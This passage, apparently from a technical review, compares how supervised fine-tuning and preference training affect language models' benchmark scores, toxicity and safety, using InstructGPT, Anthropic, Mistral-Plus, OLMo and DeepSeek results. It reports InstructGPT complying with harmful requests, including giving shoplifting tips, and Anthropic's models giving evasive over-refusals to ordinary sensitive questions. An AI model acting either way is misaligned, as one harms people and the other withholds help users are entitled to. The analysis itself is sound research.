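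The group's June experiments show more clearly what a supervised model can contribute. *Mistral-C2F* averages the weights of the long-answer model and Mistral Instruct in different proportions, and favors a mix of 70% of the first and 30% of the second. This mix scored 58.13% on MMLU, compared with 56.34% for the long-answer model and 53.72% for Mistral Instruct. On GSM8K it scored 52.62%, compared with 45.56% and 46.70% respectively. Its MT-Bench score was 7.29, well above that of Mistral-Plus.

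The authors picked the mixing proportions after seeing the benchmark scores, so the advantage is probably a little inflated. Averaging two models can also improve scores for reasons unrelated to SFT, though not every mix did. With only 10% of the long-answer model, the BBH score fell to 38.18%, below the scores of both original models. Still, adding a supervised model raised the knowledge scores in the preferred mix, when it should have lowered them if SFT had mainly destroyed knowledge.

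No independent group appears to have repeated the original experiment. The *Mistral-Plus Model Card* identifies the exact base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and the weights are public, so anyone could rerun the benchmarks with both scoring methods. The June paper uses Mistral-Plus as its strongest baseline but does not retrain it.

### The toxicity test

To measure toxicity, Zheng and colleagues used 295 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that typically lead a model to produce one particular swear word as the next token. They measured the probability of that word rather than having the models generate text. They also used the logit lens, which converts the intermediate result at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, to see where in the network the word starts to become likely. The probability rose much less in Mistral-Plus than in Mistral Instruct. Mistral-Plus was also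 lower in a second measurement, which covered five swear words on the same prompts.

According to one sentence in the paper, the probability of bad words from Mistral-Plus had "significantly increased" compared with Mistral Instruct. The paper argues in the rest of the section that the probability fell, and the next paragraph refers to a significantly lower probability. The sentence is almost certainly a slip, and quoting it alone would reverse the finding.

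The test is narrow. Many prompts stop partway through a stock phrase, such as "doesn't give a" or "scaring the", where a swear word is the most natural ending. A model that avoids it is more polite, but the word would seldom have insulted anyone. The test provides little evidence about hateful or threatening text, and the paper does not measure harmful assistance.

A bigger problem is that the comparison omits the base model. The measurements show only that Mistral-Plus produces less profanity than Mistral Instruct. This could be because SFT raised the probability of profanity and PPO left it unchanged, because SFT had no effect and PPO lowered it, or because both lowered it and PPO did so by more. Only the first explanation supports the claim that SFT makes toxic output more likely. The team had the base model and could have distinguished between these explanations by including it in the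 figures.

Earlier results in *GPT-Fathom*, by some of the same people, favour the second possibility, at least for OpenAI's models. The paper reports toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better. The base model code-davinci-002 and its supervised successor, text-davinci-002, both scored 15.0. The next version, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with PPO, scored 9.6. For the older GPT-3, the base model scored 15.6, a first supervised version 16.1 and a more advanced supervised version 14.1. These models are not a controlled experiment either, because OpenAI did not publish the data behind all of them. But the results include the base models, and toxicity barely changed with SFT and fell by about a third with PPO.

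## The first measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

The ByteDance team compared assistants from two different companies, so their scores could not separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning. Two years earlier, OpenAI had measured GPT-3 before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after PPO, and Anthropic had run RLHF without any human-written example answers. OpenAI attributed the loss of ability to reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the ByteDance team concluded, and found that its supervised model was the least toxic. Anthropic found that RLHF barely lowered its large models' benchmark scores but made some of them evasive.

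### What each stage cost GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and compared four versions: the base model, an SFT model, a PPO model, and a PPO model that also practised on ordinary pretraining text. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the last of these. Its training adds one term to the usual RLHF objective:

$$c\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

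This term rewards the model for predicting $z$, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The weight $c$ was 27.8. The team used eight such passages for every answer the model wrote during training.

The table shows the largest models' results on the tests where the team reported losses. In SQuAD and DROP, models answer questions about a passage, and DROP's questions also require steps such as counting or sorting. Both use an F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the expected one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. HellaSwag scores are percentages.

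| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
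| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO has the lowest score in seven of the eight rows. With worked examples in the prompt, it trails GPT-3 by almost 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation and 7 on DROP. The SFT model trails by 4 points on SQuAD and 5 on translation, and is slightly ahead on DROP.

Without examples in the prompt, SFT scores 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP, a loss about four fifths as large as PPO's. The gap disappears when the prompt includes examples, so the supervised model could evidently still do the task. It had probably stopped answering in the expected form. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", the correct reply "The second most common age group was 25 to 44" earns only about half marks for word overlap. PPO's loss on DROP shrinks with examples but doesn't disappear.

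HellaSwag is the best evidence in this table for the ByteDance view. The researchers scored it by the probability the model gives each possible ending, so chatty answers can't lower the result. With examples in the prompt, the SFT model lost 5 points and the PPO model lost 3. At the smallest model size, SFT also lowered the SQuAD score more than PPO did. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 52.0, the PPO model 45.4 and the SFT model 36.9.

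PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table's SFT column. The model in the table was trained for 16 passes over the example answers, while the one PPO started from was trained for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The difference between the SFT and PPO columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of PPO alone.

A longer run with the 1.3-billion-parameter model shows PPO's effect more clearly. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training, with pretraining text mixed in, and repeated the run with three random seeds. On both DROP and SQuAD, the model started above GPT-3 and ended slightly below it. Since the model had already gone through the light supervised stage, that stage seems to have raised its scores, and reinforcement learning then erased the gain.

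### How far pretraining text repaired the losses

When the prompt included worked examples, adding pretraining text to PPO training fully restored the 175-billion-parameter model's SQuAD score, raised its HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and recovered about three quarters of what PPO had lost on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered only 15% of the loss on DROP. The contractors liked the answers about as much as those from plain PPO.

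A stronger KL penalty worked less well. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3 as the reference model and raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength. The reward fell sharply, and the SQuAD and DROP scores still did not fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't use. The result makes it somewhat less likely that a KL penalty toward the base model preserved the scores of Mistral-Plus, although a small version of GPT-3 is a weak guide to Mistral 7B.

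These tests also measure little factual knowledge. SQuAD and DROP give the model a passage containing the facts it needs, HellaSwag tests common sense, and the translation tests measure a skill. OpenAI measured a loss of ability, but its results do not show whether the model forgot facts.

### Toxicity under three instructions

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread about evenly from harmless to very toxic, and scored the models' continuations with Perspective API. This sample contains more toxic prompts than usual, which inflates the absolute scores. Each model continued the prompts with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average toxicity for the largest models.

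| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

The paper's headline result is that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, though its average toxicity score in the table was only about 16% lower. With no instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT had an average score 40% higher than GPT-3's.

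This pattern makes sense because the contractors who ranked answers for training put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. The model therefore learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered tips. This makes InstructGPT a poor test of harmlessness preference training, though it does test preference training in general.

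The SFT results are harder to reconcile with the ByteDance claim. The SFT model was less toxic than GPT-3 at all three sizes and under all three instructions. It was also the least toxic of the four versions at every size, except when the models were told to be respectful. In that case, one of the PPO models scored slightly lower at each size. Human raters judged how three of the 175-billion-parameter models continued 1,729 prompts, and they also found the SFT model the least toxic.

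They also liked its continuations least and found them the least plausible. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the model may have been producing "very short or degenerate responses", though they omitted this warning from the main text of the conference version. The concern is reasonable because a very short continuation has little room for toxic content. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the continuations, so it is unclear how much of the low toxicity is due to short continuations.

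Even if short answers explained the whole reduction, that would only mean that SFT had not made GPT-3 more polite. The ByteDance claim holds only if SFT makes toxic output more likely, and OpenAI's measurements show no such increase. However, OpenAI selected the contractors who prepared its data partly for their ability to recognise sensitive speech, so the result may not hold for SFT on less carefully prepared data.

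### Anthropic's substitute for example answers

Bai and colleagues began with context distillation instead of human-written demonstrations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had introduced this method a few months earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.

The method builds on the fact that a base model will often act like an assistant if its prompt begins with examples of one. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Putting this text in front of every request is wasteful, so they trained the model to behave as if it were always there. The loss is

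$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right]$$

where $C$ is the prompt of conversations, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The original model reads the text with the conversations in front of it, and the new model reads the text alone. Training brings the new model's token probabilities close to the original's.

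Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from context distillation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63, after which a model predicts 64. Context distillation trains the new model to predict 64 even without the list in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a text.

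For the RLHF experiment, half of the text $X$ came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange questions and their top-rated answers, formatted as dialogues. A 52-billion-parameter model supplied the target probabilities for models of every size, so the largest model learned from itself. Bai and colleagues describe the step as "much more like simple prompting" than supervised learning. But it still trains the model on next-token probabilities, so their pipeline is not quite a test of RLHF on an untouched base model.

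Context distillation alone reduced toxicity, although the 14 conversations include no refusals. Askell and colleagues tested it on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, measuring toxicity with an open-source classifier. Larger base models were more toxic. Distillation lowered toxicity on both sets of prompts, and the reduction on the toxic set was much larger for models with about 12 billion parameters or more. Distillation also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changing the test's format affected those scores far more.

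### Why small models lost ability and large ones did not

Bai and colleagues then used PPO to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag, both ARC sets, Lambada, TriviaQA and the science test OpenBookQA. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, an alignment tax the researchers call "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it did.

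These large models kept their abilities without either protection OpenAI had tried. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, notes that Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text.

The KL penalty was also very weak, typically under 0.1, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted chance of only 52.5% that people will prefer the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* presents the result as a challenge to the idea of an alignment tax.

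This supports the half of the ByteDance claim that says a large enough model can learn helpfulness and harmlessness preferences without human demonstrations and keep its benchmark scores. It provides no direct evidence for the other half, that SFT does harm, because Anthropic trained no comparison model on demonstrations. SFT might explain why HellaSwag scores fell in OpenAI's plain PPO model, which had gone through SFT, and rose in Anthropic's large models, which had not, but so could any of the differences in the companies' base models, preference data and question formats.

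The gains in Anthropic's large models probably came from better use of knowledge they already had, since the gains disappeared when the base model was also given worked examples. The pattern was similar in programming. RLHF improved the large models that Anthropic had trained on Python code, but a suitable prompt alone worked slightly better.

RLHF helped the large models on every test except TriviaQA. This exception matters because TriviaQA tests whether a model can recall facts without a passage to read. The models may have forgotten facts or given answers in an unexpected form, and the reported scores don't show which.

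Forgetting may not be the main reason that small models lost ability. Bai and colleagues note that almost all of their comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the data suited the large models better. Askell and colleagues had also found that adding the 14 conversations to the prompt lowered small models' programming scores. That experiment changed no weights, so forgetting could not have caused the drop, and the conversations seem to have interfered with the programming tasks.

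The threshold of 10 billion parameters does not apply to later models. Mistral 7B falls below it, yet Mistral-Plus showed no loss on most tests. In ByteDance's evaluation framework, the original GPT-3 scored only 9 points above guessing on MMLU. Mistral 7B, with a twenty-fifth as many parameters, scored 31 points above guessing. GPT-3 had much less measurable knowledge to lose, so experiments on models from 2022 can't show how much a well-trained modern base model would forget under either method.

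### Evasive answers

Crowdworkers tested Anthropic's RLHF models by trying to provoke harmful replies and comparing the results. Anthropic did not run a toxicity classifier on the models. Models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This shows that training on harmlessness preferences had an effect, but not that it works better than training on demonstrations, because the comparison did not include an SFT model.

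The two goals also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this tendency of RLHF models the "evasion problem".

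Bai and colleagues attribute it to how easily a model can earn a high harmlessness score. The model only has to recognise a risky request and say it can't answer, whereas being helpful requires it to do the task. During training, one model's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores could still improve.

Anthropic's harmlessness data contained few examples of good behaviour, which made this worse. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, as they say a hostage negotiator would. They reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but some evasiveness remained. When asked who the most beautiful person is, a later model replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion.

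Multiple-choice tests would not detect this drawback, since a model can answer a medical question correctly and still refuse to discuss the topic with a user. Refusals might even lower a model's measured toxicity, because a stock refusal rarely contains rude language.

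## Training on preferences without a supervised stage

Anthropic's 2022 models and Mistral-Plus became usable assistants without being trained to imitate human-written answers, but both relied on PPO and a separate reward model. In 2024, several groups tested whether applying a preference loss directly to the base model would be enough. Their preference data mostly concerned helpfulness, so their results provide evidence about whether an assistant needs a supervised stage and what drawbacks that stage has, but only a little about harm.

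The supervised stage seems to be optional for benchmark scores and ordinary conversation, given a good base model and a suitable loss. Skipping it may prevent the loss of a point or two on knowledge benchmarks. Developers have mostly kept it, though. DeepSeek trained a model without it and then added it back to get readable answers, and in several open recipes the model scores best on safety right after supervised fine-tuning.

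### KTO: answers marked good or bad

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only single answers, each marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the notation used above for DPO, the losses for a good and a bad answer are

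$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta_\theta(y))\big)\right]$$

As before, $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and its frozen copy. The method estimates this divergence by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count.

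Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights are 1. A good answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If training raises the answer's log-probability by 10 and $z_0$ stays at zero, the loss falls to 0.27. But if the model does this by making that kind of text more likely after any prompt, $z_0$ may also rise by 10, which returns the loss to 0.5. The model therefore has to learn what makes the answer good for this particular prompt.

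KTO also handles mislabelled data differently from DPO. With the same $\beta$, a "good" answer 50 below the reference point has about 3% of the maximum influence on training, while DPO gives a pair with a margin of −50 more than 99% of the maximum weight. KTO's low weighting of such examples could help with noisy labels like those in HH-RLHF, but it may also give too little weight to examples that are correctly labelled but hard.

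To train with KTO on preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues mark every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad, which they call a naive assumption. Many chosen answers in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF are harmful, so KTO would push the model toward them, much as SFT does.

The main experiment used Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and smaller models from the Pythia family. The training data combined Anthropic's comparisons with two other public datasets, and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the answers SFT would have used as targets. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Every other method tested did worse without SFT. DPO models without SFT wrote far longer answers, rambled and made up entire conversations, while KTO left the average length roughly unchanged. ByteDance's long-answer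 model had a similar problem with stopping, so the problem isn't unique to PPO.

Size may matter less than the quality of the base model. With Llama 3 8B, a later and much stronger base, Ethayarajh and colleagues report these scores:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| KTO alone | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to those of a strong OpenAI model, with a correction for length. All three differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. SFT therefore looks unnecessary here, but also harmless, because the model trained without it should have been clearly ahead if SFT had destroyed much reasoning ability.

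### ORPO and the rise of rejected answers

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, dropped the separate supervised stage but kept its loss. Their method trains the base model in one pass on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The method needs no reference model, which saves memory.

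The added penalty is small compared with the SFT loss, so most of the total loss still comes from training the model to copy the chosen answer. For example, if $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for Mistral 7B, which reduces the penalty to 0.05, while the SFT loss is 0.69 per token.

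They motivated the penalty with a pilot experiment that matters for the ByteDance claim. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and tracked the probability of the rejected answers. It rose along with the probability of the chosen answers, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. This is probably because two replies to the same message overlap in topic, tone and wording.

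SFT could plausibly raise harmful output this way, because training on the less harmful reply might also teach the model to write the more harmful one. ByteDance's own explanations were less specific.

The pilot falls well short of showing that SFT raises harm. Hong and colleagues measured probabilities, not the toxicity of generated text, and most of the pairs in the dataset concern helpfulness. Both probabilities would also be expected to rise when a model trained on web text learns to write dialogue. If harmful and harmless replies each become ten times as likely, the model writes more replies, but the share of harmful ones stays the same. The model was also small, with 350 million parameters, a twentieth as many as Mistral 7B.

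With the penalty at $\lambda = 1$, the same model's probability for rejected answers fell during training, while its probability for chosen answers rose about as much as under plain SFT. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored ORPO's answers higher than SFT's in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on model size. It scored them higher than answers from SFT followed by DPO in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. The reward model was trained on the same kind of pairs as the models it scored, so these rates mainly show how well each method fitted the dataset.

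The best ORPO-trained version of Mistral 7B scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the 7.34 of Zephyr, which went through SFT and then DPO, so one training stage can evidently perform about as well as two. But ORPO includes the whole SFT loss, so its success isn't evidence against learning from examples.

### Thirteen benchmarks with and without SFT

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Insights into Alignment*. They applied four preference losses to three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version that had already gone through SFT, and Mistral Instruct v0.2. Besides DPO and KTO, they tested IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, and CPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer. The SFT data were about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and the preference data were 63,000 UltraFeedback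 pairs chosen for general chat.

The table gives the average over seven reasoning tests and the score on GSM8K, both in percent. The paper misprints the reasoning average for SFT followed by DPO as 65.64. The seven scores actually average 68.29, so the table uses that figure.

| Method | Reasoning: after SFT | From base | From Instruct | GSM8K: after SFT | From base | From Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
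| SFT only | – | 66.1 | 69.3 | – | 26.8 | 37.7 |
| DPO | 68.3 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| IPO | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 31.3 | 19.9 | 38.1 |
| CPO | 67.1 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 27.9 | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| KTO | 68.8 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

With every method, reasoning scores are two to three and a half points higher when training starts from the base model rather than the SFT model. In mathematics, skipping SFT raises scores by five to seven points for DPO, CPO and KTO but lowers them by eleven for IPO.

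On MMLU, the SFT model scored 60.9%. Preference training after SFT lowered this to between 59.1% and 59.9%, while preference training from the base model gave 62.3% to 63.1%. Saeidi and colleagues don't list a score for the base model, but Alzahrani and colleagues put it at 62.4% with a similar scoring method. So SFT on UltraChat lowered the score by about 1.5 points, and direct preference training didn't lower it. This agrees in direction with the ByteDance claim, but the difference is about a twentieth of the 27-point gap in the original Mistral-Plus paper.

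The methods rank differently on conversation. When trained from the base model, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. The paper only plots these scores, but it gives numbers for models that started from Mistral Instruct. Further SFT scored 7.47, DPO and KTO both 7.51, IPO 7.60 and CPO 7.08. Apart from CPO's, the differences are too small to mean much.

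DPO from the base model had the highest MMLU score but performed poorly in conversation. One explanation is that the model had changed the least, since Saeidi and colleagues trained it for a single pass at a very low learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$). KTO is more impressive because it improved at mathematics and performed about as well in conversation as the SFT model.

The comparison changes the training data as well as the method. The SFT model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference models were trained on UltraFeedback, and the study includes no SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. It also does not measure toxicity or refusals, and the researchers leave safety to future work.

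### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of the supervised stage

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning, without a supervised stage or preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was right or the code ran, and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

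The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), replaces PPO's critic with a comparison among several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

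R1-Zero became very good at reasoning, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the switching to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The rules rewarded correct answers, so switching from English to Chinese partway through a solution did not lower the reward.

For DeepSeek-R1, the team reintroduced supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two stages. They first trained the model on thousands of long worked solutions, including some R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). They then used reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the target language. Next, the team had this model write new solutions, kept the correct ones, and ran SFT again on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, as *A Review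 of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The initial supervised stage was meant to improve the form of the model's answers more than its ability. According to the review, it also made early reinforcement learning more stable. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a large base model can learn to reason without example answers, but its rewards did not measure harm. DeepSeek applied harmlessness training only to a model that had already been through SFT.

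### Scores after each stage in open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models, so its reports show how scores change from stage to stage. Most companies publish only their finished models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same sequence to the institute's own base models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) extended it to Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

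Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. PopQA tests factual knowledge about people and things, many of them obscure. MATH consists of competition problems. The safety score is an average over several tests, and higher is safer.

| Model | MMLU | PopQA | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 |
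| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 94.4 / 89.0 / 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 |
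| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 20.8 / 24.7 / 23.7 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 65.8 / 67.7 / 70.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 85.3 / 85.2 / 86.4 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 30.9 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 83.6 |

DPO raised MMLU scores by two to four points in the five models that don't write out long reasoning, and mathematics scores by much more in most of them. It might have recovered ability that SFT had suppressed, added new ability, or led the models to give better-formed answers. The tables don't include scores for the base models, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

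PopQA is closer to a pure test of stored facts. The Tülu models' scores hardly changed, except for a drop of about two points after DPO at 70B. The OLMo models' scores rose by around four points with DPO, then fell with reinforcement learning, by as much as 6.6 points in the 7B Instruct model. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated runs of this test differ by only about 0.2 points, so the drop isn't noise. It is unclear whether the model forgot facts or became less willing to guess.

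One result from the OLMo 3 project favours training on preferences over imitation. When the team continued SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B, their model got worse. Scores improved when they instead used Qwen 3 32B's answers as the chosen half of DPO pairs, with answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected half, so the answers were still useful for comparison after they had stopped being useful to imitate. But the model had already been through a large supervised stage, so this result shows the limits of further SFT. In a single run with the 7B Think model, the average over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both.

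### Safety after the supervised stage

Four of the seven models were safest after SFT, namely all three Tülu sizes and the 32B Instruct model. The 8B Tülu model lost 7.6 points on safety between SFT and the final version. The 7B Instruct model was safest after DPO, but by a negligible 0.4 points. Both Think models became safer at every stage. The 32B Think model gained 18 points from reinforcement learning, most of it when the team extended the run from 750 steps to 2,300.

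Safety prompts made up about 12% of the Tülu models' SFT data and 15% of their preference pool, by Lambert and colleagues' counts, so a lack of them in the preference data doesn't explain the drop in safety. The behavior the pairs reward may matter more. In OLMo 3, many pairs simply rank a strong model's answer above a weak model's, which teaches ability. A fall in safety after this kind of DPO isn't evidence that harmlessness preferences would have the same effect.

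*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) supplied the missing results for the base model. It tested twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
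| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |

SFT accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers. It cut the Think model's unsafe answers by 77% on one test and 61% on the other, although only about 4% of its examples concerned safety. The Instruct model went through a second round of SFT, starting from the Think model's SFT checkpoint (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026), and its rate of unsafe answers fell by roughly another two thirds. DPO then raised the rate in both branches. For the Think model, this conflicts with the institute's own safety score, which rose slightly after DPO, so the effect of that stage depends on the test.

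These numbers count against the idea that SFT by itself makes a model more harmful. However, they measure compliance with harmful requests, and a model could refuse more often while also swearing more. The SFT data also deliberately included safe answers to dangerous prompts, whereas the chosen answers in HH-RLHF are often unsafe.

### Open recipes in 2026

Two 2026 papers that followed an open recipe kept the supervised stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) used OLMo 3's procedure with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but left out the reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (October 2026) ran all three stages on the 7B base model, with two passes over the data at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and one pass at $1\times10^{-6}$ for DPO. Because the SFT learning rate was 80 times as high, that stage can be expected to change the model more, for better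 or worse, whatever its loss. Differences in scores between stages therefore reflect step size as well as training method.

OLMo 3 includes a branch without SFT or DPO. The RL-Zero models start reinforcement learning from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mix. Ettinger and colleagues built them to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, not as assistants for the public. Their training still included example answers, because the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining. None of the versions aims for harmlessness, so the branch is not a modern counterpart to Mistral-Plus.

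## Supervised and preference training compared on the same data

In the open recipes, the training data changed along with the training method, so either could explain a rise or fall in safety. A fairer comparison uses one dataset for both methods, with SFT on the chosen answers and preference training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Several researchers have done this with HH-RLHF, which was also used to train Mistral-Plus.

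Their results support part of the ByteDance claim about toxicity. SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen answers seems to make models slightly more toxic, and preference training usually makes them less so. But SFT on better answers lowers toxicity. When one group trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, DPO without SFT lowered MMLU accuracy about three times as much as SFT did.

### Toxicity before and after each stage

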